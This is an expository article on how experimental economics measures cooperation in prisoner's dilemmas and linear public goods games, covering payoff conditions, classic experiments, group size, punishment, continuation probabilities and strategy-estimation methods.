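# Cooperation measured as contributions in prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games

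## The two games and what "cooperate" means in them

In experimental economics and social psychology, cooperation usually means a choice that people make in a small game for money, most often a prisoner's dilemma or a public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a public goods game, each member of a group receives an endowment of money or tokens and divides it between a private account and a shared account that pays everyone. Researchers report a cooperation rate, which is the share of choices that are cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma and the mean contribution as a share of the endowment in the public goods game.

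*The Cooperation Databank* (Spadaro, Tiddi and colleagues, 2022) covers 2,636 studies from 1958 to 2017, with 356,283 participants in 78 societies. Every study used one of the two games or a resource dilemma, in which players take from a common stock instead of giving to it.

### Social dilemmas

These games are social dilemmas. *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980) defines these as situations in which each person earns more by defecting, whatever the others do, yet everyone earns more if all cooperate than if all defect. In one of its examples, the authorities in Eugene, Oregon, asked residents to walk or cycle during pollution alerts. Any one resident was better off driving, since a single car made no noticeable difference to the air. But if everyone drove, they all breathed worse air than if they had all left their cars at home.

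Dawes also put the definition in symbols. Let D(m) be what a defector earns when m of the N players cooperate, and let C(m) be what a cooperator earns when m players cooperate, herself included. A game is a social dilemma if

D(m) > C(m + 1) for every m from 0 to N − 1, and C(N) > D(0).

When m others cooperate, a player earns D(m) by defecting and C(m + 1) by joining them. The inequality D(m) > C(m + 1) means that she always earns less by joining. Defection is therefore a dominant strategy, one that earns her the most whatever the others do, so she does not need to predict their choices.

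In Dawes's "give some" game, each of five players either keeps $8 or has the experimenter give $3 to each of the other four. If three of the others give, a player who keeps ends up with $17 and a player who gives ends up with $9. A player always earns $8 more by keeping, however many others give. Yet all five earn more if everyone gives ($12 each) than if everyone keeps ($8 each).

The definition compares each person's payoff only with what that person could have earned otherwise. Dawes avoided comparing payoffs between people because he saw no easy way to weigh a driver's convenience against harm to a cyclist's lungs. The definition covers only external payoffs, such as money, fuel or clean air, and does not specify what the players care about.

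### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, ran an early experiment with the prisoner's dilemma in 1950, in which two colleagues played it 100 times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. In the story, a prosecutor separates two suspects and invites each to confess. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, they get moderate sentences, and if both stay silent, they get light ones. Staying silent is the cooperative move because "cooperate" here means cooperating with the other prisoner.

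The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) gives the usual names for the four payoffs:

| A player's own payoff | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R (reward) | S (sucker) |
| Player defects | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Defection is dominant because T > R and P > S, but both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection because R > P. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither player can gain by changing only their own move.

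When the same two people play many rounds, experimenters usually add the condition 2R > T + S. Suppose T = 10, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0. The ordering T > R > P > S holds, but two players who take turns exploiting each other average 5 a round, more than the 4 they would get from steady cooperation. Half of their moves would be recorded as defections, even though the pair was working together about as well as the game allows. With the extra condition, a pair does best by cooperating in every round.

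The sacrifice is easier to see when the game is written in terms of costs and benefits. In *Translucent Players* (2016), a player who cooperates pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, with b > c. Then T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. These payoffs satisfy both conditions of the prisoner's dilemma. They are ordered T > R > P > S, and 2R > T + S because 2R = 2(b − c) and T + S = b − c.

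### The public goods game

Most public goods experiments use the linear voluntary contribution mechanism (VCM), in which every token in the shared account pays each member the same fixed amount. With n players, an endowment of E tokens each and a contribution g from each player, player i earns

E − gᵢ + MPCR × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ).

The marginal per capita return (MPCR) is what each group member, including the contributor, earns from one token in the group account. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) define it in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* as the ratio of benefit to cost when a player moves one token from the private account to the group account.

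A player who contributes one token gives up 1 and gets back the marginal per capita return (MPCR). If the MPCR is below 1, she loses by contributing however much the others contribute, so contributing nothing is her dominant strategy. The group of n players together gives up 1 and receives n × MPCR, so it gains if the MPCR is above 1/n. The game is a dilemma only when both conditions hold, which means 1/n < MPCR < 1. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) includes this range in its definition of the game.

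Some papers describe the same game using r, the factor by which the experimenter multiplies the shared pot before dividing it equally. Then r is n × MPCR and the condition becomes 1 < r < n. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) explains that contributions bring the group no benefit when r is below 1, and that when r is above n, contributing always leaves the contributor with more money, so a player who cares only about money would put in everything.

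In a large group, contributions can benefit the group even when the marginal per capita return (MPCR) is very low. Isaac and colleagues ran groups of 40 with an MPCR of only 0.03, so a player got back 0.03 tokens for each token she contributed. The group as a whole received 40 × 0.03 = 1.2 tokens, a net gain of 0.2. Their groups of four with an MPCR of 0.30 had the same net gain per token.

*Public Goods*, Ledyard's (1993) survey of the early experiments, introduces the public goods game with four undergraduates who have $5 each. Each privately puts some amount in an envelope, and the experimenter doubles the total and divides it equally among the four. A dollar in the envelope returns 50 cents to its giver and $1.50 to the other three combined. If all four give everything, each takes home $10.

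### One example that is both games

Two players each have 20 tokens and can give all or none of them to a shared account with an MPCR of 0.6. If both give, the account holds 40 tokens and each player receives 0.6 × 40 = 24. If neither gives, each keeps 20. If only one gives, each receives 0.6 × 20 = 12, so the giver ends up with 12 and the other player, who kept 20, ends up with 32.

| A player's own earnings | Other gives 20 | Other keeps 20 |
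|---|---|---|
| Player gives 20 | 24 | 12 |
| Player keeps 20 | 32 | 20 |

So T = 32, R = 24, P = 20 and S = 12. This public goods game is a prisoner's dilemma because T > R > P > S and 2R = 48 exceeds T + S = 44. It also fits the cost-and-benefit form, because giving costs a player 8 tokens net and brings the other player 12.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma for any endowment E and any return m between 1/2 and 1. The payoffs are T = E(1 + m), R = 2mE, P = E and S = mE. T exceeds R, and P exceeds S, exactly when m is below 1. R exceeds P exactly when m is above 1/2, which is 1/n for two players, and the condition against taking turns is also met exactly when m > 1/2. *Evolutionary games on graphs* also notes that a public goods game with two players and two options, everything or nothing, becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

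Dawes reports Hamburger's 1973 result that an N-person dilemma is equivalent to playing the same two-person prisoner's dilemma against every other member at once, provided that the payoffs to cooperators and defectors rise along parallel straight lines as the number of cooperators grows. The linear game meets this condition. In Ledyard's game, giving a dollar costs the giver 50 cents net and brings each of the other three players 50 cents, as if she had spent about 17 cents per player to give each one 50. But she cannot give to one player and refuse another.

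In a prisoner's dilemma with two moves, the experimenter records whether each player cooperates, while in a public goods game the experimenter records how much each player contributes. Averaging those contributions hides how they varied between players. If two members of a group of four each give all 20 of their tokens and the other two give none, the cooperation rate is 50%. It is also 50% if all four give 10, and the group earns the same total in both cases.

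### One round or many

People play a one-shot game once. In a repeated game they play several rounds, and their early choices can affect later ones. If everyone knows which round is the last, self-interested players can reason backwards. The last round is a one-shot game, so they defect in it. Cooperating in the round before can't change that, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. Isaac and colleagues use this reasoning to predict zero contributions in all ten rounds.

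Players cannot reason backward from the last round if they do not know which round will be the last, for instance when there is a fixed chance, called the continuation probability, that each round will be followed by another. Self-interested players may then cooperate to keep a profitable relationship going. John Nash drew this distinction between known and unknown endings in his comments on a draft of Flood's report. He also observed that although Flood's subjects did not defect in all of their hundred rounds, this did not show that defection would be irrational in a single round.

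Dawes set aside two-person repeated games as unrepresentative of social dilemmas because each player knows for certain what the other did and can reward or punish it on the next move. Citing work by Amnon Rapoport, he argued that the repeated game is not a dilemma if players can influence each other's later choices.

### Choice, strategy and motive

"Cooperate" can name a choice, a strategy or a motive, and the experimental literature moves between them rather freely.

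The experimenter records a choice, either a move in one round or a contribution of, say, 12 tokens out of 20. *Empirically testing a relationship between cooperation and the prime numbers* defines cooperation at the level of the choice, as a decision to bear a cost that benefits others even when they could free-ride. It applies the word both to bacteria that produce siderophores and to people who share irrigation.

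A strategy is a plan for the whole repeated game that specifies a move for every possible history. One well-known strategy, "grim", is to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect in every later round. Two grim players will cooperate in all ten rounds of a ten-round game, and their record will look the same as that of two people who would have cooperated whatever the other did. If a grim player meets someone who defects from the start, she cooperates once and defects nine times, so the same strategy produces a cooperation rate of 10% instead of 100%.

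A motive is the reason for the choice. Dawes distinguished payoffs, which the experimenter sets, from utilities, the values that guide a decision. He wrote that few of us would choose $500 for ourselves and nothing for a friend over $498 each. In the two-player example, giving costs a player 8 tokens and brings the other player 12, so she will give if she values a token for the other player at more than two thirds of a token for herself. The game is then a dilemma in its payoffs but not in her utilities. In Ledyard's game the threshold is only one third, because giving brings the others more for each dollar it costs her. Someone who values others' money at half her own would therefore keep everything in the two-player game and give everything in Ledyard's.

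Even in a single anonymous round, a player may give for reasons other than concern for others. She may be following a rule about sharing. Or she may see that the pair earns 1.2 tokens from each token in the shared account, mistake that for her own return, and give all 20 of her tokens in the hope of earning more for herself. An observer can't tell from the amount she gives which reason she had.

Definitions often go beyond the choice and imply a motive. The encyclopedia entry *Defection* defines its subject by action and payoff, yet lists "selfish" and "cheating" among the synonyms. *The impact of unfairness experience on cooperative behavior* describes cooperative behaviour as a choice that suppresses short-term self-interest to maximise collective benefits, which assumes that the player saw the conflict and resolved it that way on purpose. The inference from choice to motive can also be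 deliberate. *The determinants of trust*, a survey in six countries, asked participants what they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. It took the slope of each person's answers as a measure of conditional cooperation, which is a strategy, and used that measure as a proxy for reciprocity, which is a disposition.

Experimenters can observe players' choices, but what those choices reveal about strategies and motives is disputed. Dawes held that the action a person chooses must, by definition, have greater utility for that person than the alternative. If a player has misread the payoffs, this is at best true of the game she thinks she is playing. Dawes did recognize that understanding matters, and he hypothesized that people must understand the dilemma before moral or altruistic concerns can move them.

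Researchers interpret contributions in roughly three ways. Some count the choice itself as cooperation, whatever the motive, so they can measure cooperation without a theory of motives. Others think contributions reveal social preferences, a willingness to give up income because of the effect on others or because of how one's income compares with theirs. On this view, the most common type of player is the conditional cooperator, who gives more when others give more or when she expects them to. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, contrast this with a third view, that many contributions come from confused, self-interested players who have not yet worked out which choice earns them the most.

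## The linear public goods experiment: design and standard results

Participants, most often students, usually sit at computer terminals where they cannot see each other's screens. They read instructions and often answer control questions, such as what a player would earn if she gave half her tokens and the others gave nothing. Each participant then receives an endowment of tokens and decides how many to put in the shared account, without talking to the others or knowing their choices. The computer shows each player the group's total contribution and her own earnings. In a repeated game, each round begins with a fresh endowment, and players cannot carry tokens over. The experimenter either keeps the groups together for the whole session or reshuffles them after every round. At the end, each participant receives her accumulated earnings in cash.

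Suppose that four players have 20 tokens each and the MPCR is 0.4. If each player gives everything or nothing, there are five possible outcomes:

| Players who give all 20 | A giver earns | A player who keeps all 20 earns |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 32 | – |
| Three | 24 | 44 |
| Two | 16 | 36 |
| One | 8 | 28 |
| None | – | 20 |

Each of the four players earns 32 if everyone gives their full endowment and 20 if nobody gives anything. A lone free rider earns 44 and a lone giver earns 8. Whatever the others do, a player earns 12 more by keeping everything than by giving everything, but each token she gives raises the group's total earnings by 0.6. She can also give part of her endowment, and earns 38 if she gives 10 while the others each give 20.

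### From Marwell and Ames to Isaac and Walker

The sociologists Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames began the first systematic research on these choices in the 1970s. Ledyard describes how they recruited 256 high school students, mailed them instructions, and collected their decisions by telephone. The students divided tokens between a private exchange that paid one cent per token and a group exchange that paid everyone. Each student had about $5 at stake. On average they put 57% of their tokens into the group exchange, far more than economists expected.

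This game was not yet linear, because the payoff from the group exchange jumped when contributions reached 44% of all tokens. A student who thought the group was close to that point could earn more by giving. Marwell and Ames removed the big jump in a second experiment and still found contributions of 51%, though the payoff still rose in smaller steps. They had also told half of the students in the first experiment that their groups had 80 members, when every group had four. Ledyard objects that once an experimenter has lied about one thing, nobody can be sure what the participants believe about the rest.

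Experimental economists suspected a flaw and tried to make the contributions disappear. Isaac, McCue and Plott (1985) had groups of ten make the same decision repeatedly. The groups earned 50% of the maximum gain in the first round, much as Marwell and Ames would have predicted, but only 9% by the fifth. Kim and Walker (1984) found a similar fall, from 41% in the first round to 11% in the third.

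Isaac, Walker and Thomas (1984) then built the design that most later experiments copied. Students at the University of Arizona received all their instructions from a computer, which kept the wording identical and the experimenter out of the way. They played ten rounds and knew there would be ten. A token in the private account paid one cent, and the group account had none of the jumps in Marwell and Ames's payoffs. The experimenters varied both the size of the group and the MPCR, and Ledyard gives the average contributions:

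| | MPCR 0.3 | MPCR 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of 4 | 19% | 57% |
| Groups of 10 | 33% | 59% |

They varied group size and the MPCR separately because a larger group has more members, and each member may also get less back from a token, as when more people crowd into the same park. Each column of the table holds the MPCR fixed and changes only the number of players. At an MPCR of 0.75, group size hardly affected contributions, and at 0.3 the larger groups gave more. Comparing groups of four at 0.75 with groups of ten at 0.3 shows the effect of crowding. A token brings the whole group 3 tokens in both cases, but each player's share is smaller in the larger group. Contributions were 57% in the groups of four and 33% in the groups of ten.

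In *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, Isaac and Walker (1988) ran experiments with the same two group sizes and the same two returns. Larger groups did worse when the MPCR fell as the group grew. When the MPCR was held constant, they found no statistically significant effect of size, and what difference there was favoured the groups of ten. This contradicted the common belief that a larger group in itself makes people free ride more.

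### The starting level and the decline

Ledyard puts typical contributions in a single round at 40–60% of what would be best for the group. When people play repeatedly without a threshold, contributions usually fall. He lists ten studies that found a significant decline, and only two that found none in some or all of their groups. Chaudhuri's (2011) survey of later experiments describes the same starting level and decline.

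Contributions vary a good deal around the average. In the 1984 experiment, they fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the tenth. Nearly all of that fall came from the groups with an MPCR of 0.3, whose contributions dropped from 43% to 17%. The groups with an MPCR of 0.75 started at 60% and were still at 57% in the last round. Contributions in a single round ranged from 0%, in an experienced group of four with the low MPCR, to 83%, in an inexperienced group of four with the high MPCR.

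People who had played before gave less, an average of 37% against 47% for newcomers. This suggests that they had learned something, but it could have been about the payoffs or about other people. Zero is also the lowest possible contribution, so any mistake by a player who means to keep everything will raise the average.

Individuals often change their contributions sharply between rounds. Isaac and colleagues call this "pulsing" and suggest that some players may be trying to signal to the others. A smooth decline in the average is therefore not evidence that each person is gradually giving less.

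### What raises and lowers contributions

Ledyard considered only two influences both strong and replicable, the MPCR and communication. Kim and Walker raised the MPCR twice during their sessions, from 0.02 to 0.05 and then to 0.07, and contributions rose significantly each time. Palfrey and Prisbrey (1993) varied the incentive more finely by randomly drawing the value each player received for keeping a token. A model with one variable, the return from giving relative to that private value, correctly predicted 83% of the decisions.

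The effect of the MPCR is less regular in first rounds. In the 1984 experiment, contributions in experienced groups of ten began at 46% with the low return and 44% with the high one. A higher MPCR also makes giving both cheaper for the giver and more valuable to everyone else, so a rise in contributions does not show which of these mattered to the players.

Communication increases cooperation more than it would if players were purely self-interested, since nothing forces them to keep a promise to contribute. Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee (1977) put people in groups of up to eight for a single choice between cooperating and defecting. About 31% cooperated when they could not talk or could talk only about something irrelevant, and 72% did when they could discuss the dilemma. A chance to get acquainted was therefore not enough to raise cooperation. In repeated games, groups that could talk have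 contributed more than 80%.

Promises may explain part of this. Orbell, Dawes and van de Kragt (1990) studied groups of fourteen and concluded that people felt bound by their promises only if everyone in the group had promised. This happened in about half of the groups. Simply announcing a choice did not have the same effect. When Sell and Wilson (1990) let players announce whether they would contribute, contributions averaged 34% if nobody could check what the others then did and 59% if they could.

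Experimenters reshuffle groups so that players have less strategic reason to give, since they are less likely to meet the same people again. Andreoni (1988) compared fixed and reshuffled groups of five, in which each player had 50 tokens and the MPCR was 0.5. Players gave an average of 16.6 tokens in fixed groups and 20.7 in reshuffled groups, although the strategic account implies that fixed groups should give more. Contributions in both started at about half the endowment and fell to 5.8 and 12.2 tokens, respectively, by the tenth round.

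I would not treat that order as settled based on a single experiment. Zelmer's (2003) meta-analysis, *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, points the other way, with groups that stayed together contributing more across the studies it covers. It also supports the positive effects of communication and a higher MPCR.

### Very large groups

Groups of ten are still much smaller than a city or a profession. Isaac and colleagues ran the experiment with groups of 40 and 100 by letting students log in over several days and rewarding most of them with course credit, worth up to three points on their final grade. They first checked whether these changes affected behaviour in small groups, and only one of 40 comparisons with the earlier cash experiments showed a significant difference.

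At an MPCR of 0.3, the groups of 40 and 100 contributed more than the groups of 4 and 10. At 0.75, group size had no discernible effect. The large groups gave about as much at 0.3 as at 0.75, and the MPCR affected their contributions only when the experimenters cut it to 0.03 in groups of 40.

One explanation, which Ledyard attributes to these experimenters, is that people are willing to give if enough others also give for the givers to come out ahead. Each giver recovers her tokens once the number of full givers exceeds 1/MPCR. At an MPCR of 0.3 this takes four people, which is everyone in a group of four but only 4% of a group of 100. At 0.03 it takes 34 people, or 85% of a group of 40. The explanation roughly matches the pattern of contributions, although each person would still earn more by keeping her tokens.

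The figures for groups of 100 understate what participating students gave, because the computer recorded a contribution of zero whenever a student failed to log in for a round. In the later rounds, roughly 35–45% of players were absent. By the last round, 35–40% of recorded contributions were zeros, so most of these may have been absences. If 40% of players are absent and the recorded average is 35%, the players who took part gave about 58%. This would also fit three cash sessions with groups of 40, in which people made all ten decisions in one sitting and contributed more than the students who played for credit.

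Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues (2019), in *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games*, studied groups of up to 1,000 people. The Spanish volunteers had to answer three control questions, then made one decision a day for two weeks. Across all groups, people contributed an average of 46.6% of their endowment in the first round. Contributions rose slightly for a few rounds, then declined more slowly than in typical small groups. Average contributions in the group of 1,000 were indistinguishable from those in a comparison group of 100.

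Pereda and colleagues varied the MPCR as well as group size, so their comparison does not isolate the effect of size. They reduced the MPCR from 0.1 in the smaller group to 0.01 in the larger one, so that a point contributed brought the whole group 10 points in both. They also had only one group of 1,000. Other evidence is mixed. Pereda and colleagues report that Weimann and colleagues found similar behaviour in small and large groups, while Diederich and colleagues found that contributions declined more slowly in large ones.

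In the same experiment, some groups of 100 saw how many people had given each amount, but not the mean. Their members moved towards giving everything or nothing, whereas people who saw only the mean tended to give intermediate amounts. The average contributions were not very different, so comparing averages alone would miss this difference in behaviour.

### Adding punishment

In the standard game, a player can respond to a free rider only by giving less herself, which also hurts the people who gave. Fehr and Gächter (2000) added a second stage to the four-player game with 20 tokens and an MPCR of 0.4. After seeing each person's contribution, players could pay to reduce anyone's earnings. Each punishment point they bought cut the target's earnings from that round by 10%.

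A lone free rider in this game earns 44 tokens, compared with the 32 she would have earned by contributing. If each of the other three players assigns her one punishment point, at a cost of one token each, she loses 13.2 tokens and ends up with 30.8, less than if she had contributed. But because punishing is costly, a player who cares only about her own money would rather leave it to someone else. In the last round, or when she will not meet the free rider again, such a player has no reason to punish.

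People punished anyway. In groups that stayed together, contributions averaged about 85% of the endowment with punishment and just under 40% without it. In reshuffled groups, they averaged just under 60% with punishment and just under 20% without it. Punishment also reversed the usual decline in contributions.

Punishment can also work in large groups, even though each person can hope that someone else will do the punishing. In *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, Xu, Cadsby and colleagues compared groups of four and 40, holding the MPCR constant. Punishment was effective at both sizes, and the gain in efficiency was larger in the groups of 40.

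A contribution rate of 85% means different things in the games with and without punishment. When there is no punishment, every token given costs the giver money, but a player who expects to be punished may give simply because giving is cheaper.

### Why the design became standard, and what it leaves out

The linear game is easy to explain and run. The group size and the MPCR determine how a contributed token affects everyone's earnings, and this effect stays the same however many tokens are already in the account. The experimenter therefore knows in advance which choice is selfish and which is best for the group. Players can also contribute intermediate amounts, which a prisoner's dilemma with two moves does not allow.

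The MPCR also lets researchers compare incentives across games that look quite different. In the 1977 experiment by Dawes and his colleagues, cooperating meant giving up $9.50 so that every member received $1.50. Ledyard converts this into an MPCR of about 0.16, which he can compare with those in the economists' experiments. Such comparisons have limits, though. He counts at least twelve choices an experimenter must make even in a simple session, from the number of players to whether payment is private, and notes that at least one study had found a significant effect for each of them.

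Many public goods have a threshold, such as the cost of a bridge, below which contributions achieve nothing. The linear game has none. With a threshold, a player may earn more by giving if her contribution completes the total, so keeping everything is no longer a dominant strategy. Suleiman and Rapoport (1992) gave each of five players five tokens and varied the total they had to reach:

| Tokens required | Average contribution | Groups that reached the threshold |
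|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 85% |
| 15 | 66% | 80% |
| 20 | 73% | 39% |

People contributed most in the groups that failed most often, so ranking these groups by cooperation rate alone would get their order of success mostly wrong.

The standard game also gives everyone the same endowment and the same return. Of the five comparisons with unequal groups that Ledyard reviews, three found lower contributions under inequality, one found this only with a high threshold, and one found no effect. Unequal endowments also make contributions harder to compare, because 10 tokens can be one player's whole endowment and a quarter of another's.

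Finally, the public good is only money. Peter Bohm tried something closer to the real problem in 1972, when he asked people how much they would pay to see a television programme. He varied the payment rules to test whether people would understate its value when they expected to pay the amount they stated, and found no significant differences between the groups who faced a possible charge. But he did not know what the programme was worth to each person, so he could not tell an honest low answer from an attempt to free ride. In an experiment with tokens, the experimenter knows the value of the good because she sets it.

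## First view: cooperation is the choice itself, whatever the motive

On the behavioural view, a participant cooperates if she makes the cooperative move, whatever her reason, and the payoffs determine which move that is. Three participants who make that move have all cooperated, even if one wants to help her partner, another expects something back, and the third misread the screen.

An experimenter can directly observe whether a player cooperates, so researchers who disagree about human nature will still count the same moves. With payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a player who cooperates instead of defecting loses 2 if her partner cooperates and 1 if her partner defects. Her partner gains 3 or 4 respectively, whatever her motive. Similarly, to predict whether a fishery will last, researchers need to know how many fish people leave in the water, and people's reasons for leaving them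 matter much less.

Researchers can also count the cooperative moves of players such as bacteria or learning algorithms without deciding what motives, if any, they have. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with either an AI chatbot or another person. When the players could chat before every round, people cooperated in 85% of rounds with the chatbot, about 8 percentage points more than with a person, although the gap was no longer statistically significant in the last three games. The chatbot cooperated in the first round of at least nine games out of ten.

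Different experiments use different payoffs. To compare them, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) rescales every game so that mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. Two numbers then describe each game. The gain from defecting on a cooperator is g = (T − R)/(R − P), and the loss from cooperating with a defector is ℓ = (P − S)/(R − P). In the example, g is 1 and ℓ is 0.5. Rescaling let Dal Bó and Fréchette pool 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers. They found that the original scale of the payoffs had no significant effect on behaviour.

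Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1965) belongs to an early research programme in psychology in which researchers varied the payoffs, the number of rounds and the other player's strategy, and measured how often people cooperated. They also built indices to predict cooperation from the payoffs. Pairs often played hundreds of rounds, but participants usually played only one repeated game, so they couldn't apply what they had learned in a new game with someone else.

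### How self-interested players can cooperate

Two people who care only about their own earnings can cooperate in every round if they expect to meet again. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability δ. One player uses the grim strategy, cooperating until the other defects and then defecting forever. The other wants to earn as much as possible.

If she always cooperates, she expects to earn

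R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

If she defects at once, she earns T in that round. Her partner will defect from then on, so she does best to keep defecting too, and expects

T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperating pays at least as well when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this equilibrium threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A player who defects gains 2 now and gives up 2 in every later round. At δ = 0.5 she can expect one later round, so she breaks even. Waiting to defect doesn't help her, because she faces the same comparison in every round as long as both have cooperated so far. Her partner's threat is also credible, since defecting is the best reply to someone who always defects.

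Two grim players are therefore in equilibrium once δ reaches the threshold. They cooperate in every round, though neither would cooperate in a one-shot game. But always defecting is also an equilibrium, at any δ, and a player who cooperates with a defector receives S in the first round. Whether she should take that risk depends on how likely she thinks her partner is to cooperate.

Game theorists call a strategy risk-dominant if it is the best reply to a partner who is equally likely to choose either of two strategies. A repeated game has infinitely many strategies, but Blonski and Spagnolo simplified the problem by considering only grim and always defect. At δ = 0.6, the example gives these expected earnings:

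| Her strategy | Partner plays grim | Partner always defects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | 7.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Always defect | 6.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

The averages are equal, so 0.6 is the risk-dominance threshold for these payoffs. In general, grim does at least as well against an even mixture if

R/(1 − δ) + S + δP/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ) + P/(1 − δ).

The terms δP/(1 − δ) cancel. Multiplying by 1 − δ then leaves R − P ≥ (1 − δ)(T − S), or

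δ ≥ (T + P − S − R)/(T − S).

The sucker's payoff S appears in this condition but not in the equilibrium threshold, because a player who is certain her partner will cooperate never expects to receive it.

The higher δ is, the less confident she needs to be that her partner plays grim. At δ = 0.5, playing grim earns her as much as always defecting only if she is certain that her partner plays grim. At 0.6 she needs to think this 50% likely, at 0.75 only 20%, and at 0.9 about 6%. Game theorists call this required probability the size of the basin of attraction of always defecting. When the basin is small, cooperating has the higher expected payoff even for someone with serious doubts about her partner.

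### What people do as the thresholds change

Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced the random ending in 1978. As they raised the continuation probability from 0.105 to 0.895, first-round cooperation increased only from 19% to 36%. But each participant played just one repeated game under each condition.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, gave people much more practice. They had 266 students at New York University play between 23 and 77 repeated games each, and the computer assigned partners at random for every new game. T was 50, P was 25 and S was 12 points throughout. The experimenters varied R and δ between sessions, which produced six combinations. The last two rows of the table give the share of people who cooperated in the first round of a game, averaged over all games:

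| | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium threshold | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Risk-dominance threshold | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Cooperation at δ = 0.5 | 10% | 19% | 39% |
| Cooperation at δ = 0.75 | 26% | 61% | 85% |

First-round choices are better for comparison because players have not yet reacted to their partners, and because a random ending makes some games longer than others.

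This pattern emerged only with experience. In participants' first game with R = 40, 54% cooperated at δ = 0.5 and 37% at δ = 0.75, even though the incentive to cooperate is stronger at the higher δ. Where δ was below the equilibrium threshold, first-round cooperation fell from 29% in games that began within the first ten rounds of the session to 6% in those that began after about round 110. Where δ lay between the equilibrium and risk-dominance thresholds, it fell from 31% to 22%. Above the risk-dominance threshold, it rose from 47% to 71%, although three of the nine sessions there ended with less cooperation than they started with.

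The pooled data show the same effect of practice. For payoffs like Roth and Murnighan's, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising the continuation probability δ from 0.105 to 0.895 increases first-round cooperation by about 13 percentage points in a person's first game and 61 points in the fifteenth. Language models may differ, since GPT-4 did not respond to δ in work that Anwar and Georgalos cite.

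By the seventh game, 14% of people cooperated in the first round when δ was below the equilibrium threshold, compared with 49% when it was above. For the risk-dominance threshold, the figures were 16% and 56%. Most of the participants came from papers by one or both of these economists, but the main results also held in other researchers' data.

Exceeding either threshold does not ensure high cooperation. At δ = 0.875, cooperation was 86% in a game with g and ℓ both equal to 1/3, but only about a third in a game with g = 0.5 and ℓ = 3.5, although cooperation was risk-dominant in both. Hardly anyone cooperated in another game with δ = 0.75, g = 1 and ℓ = 8, which is equivalent to keeping the payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 but lowering S from 0 to −15. The equilibrium threshold in that game is still 0.5. Cooperation rates were high only where cooperating was worthwhile even for someone with considerable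 doubts that her partner would cooperate.

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó compared games that ended at random with games that had a known number of rounds and the same expected length. People cooperated more when they did not know which round would be the last, as the theory implies. They also understood the odds fairly well, guessing 3.81 rounds on average when the expected length was four.

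### Estimating strategies from choices

If people cooperate to keep a profitable relationship going, they should stop when their partners defect. Economists test this by estimating which strategies people use, but they can rarely identify one strategy from a person's moves, because unconditional cooperation and the grim strategy (defecting forever after the first defection) produce the same moves until someone defects.

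The usual solution is the strategy frequency estimation method, which Dal Bó and Fréchette developed for their 2011 experiment. The researcher lists candidate strategies. For each participant and each strategy, she counts the rounds in which the participant's choice differed from the one that strategy would have prescribed, given what had happened up to then. The method assumes that each person sticks to one strategy but sometimes makes a mistake.

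Suppose that a partner cooperates in every round except the second, and a participant plays C, C, D, D, D. With a 5% chance of a mistake in each round, the candidates compare as follows:

| Candidate | What it would have played | Mismatches | Probability of her moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | C, C, D, D, D | 0 | 77% |
| Tit-for-tat | C, C, D, C, C | 2 | 0.2% |
| Always defect | D, D, D, D, D | 2 | 0.2% |
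| Always cooperate | C, C, C, C, C | 3 | 0.01% |

Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's previous move. Five rounds are enough to favour grim strongly here, but only because the partner defected once.

If a participant's choices match a candidate strategy m times and differ from it n times, and the chance of a mistake is ε, the probability of those choices under that strategy is (1 − ε)ᵐεⁿ. For each participant, the researcher weights each strategy's probability by the unknown share of people using it and adds up the results, then multiplies these sums across participants. A computer finds the shares and the mistake rate that make the observed choices most likely.

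In the 2011 experiment, an estimated 92% of participants used the strategy "always defect" when the reward for mutual cooperation (R) was 32 and the probability of another round (δ) was 0.5. With R = 48 and δ = 0.75, the estimates were zero for always defect and 56% for tit-for-tat. In later work covering 17 treatments, always defect, grim and tit-for-tat accounted for most of the strategies used in 15 treatments, and unconditional cooperation accounted for 8% or less in 16. So most people who cooperated were prepared to stop if their partner defected, which the cooperation rate alone would not show.

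But these shares depend on the list of candidate strategies. With R = 40 and δ = 0.75, the original list of six gave unconditional cooperation a share of 30%. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber later analyzed the same treatment with eleven strategies, and that share fell to zero. If the list omits a popular strategy, the method assigns its users to the most similar candidate, so it can count people who forgive a single defection as unconditional cooperators. When the list is complete, the method does recover the right shares from simulated data. Its results also broadly agreed with the strategies people chose when Dal Bó and Fréchette asked them to specify one directly.

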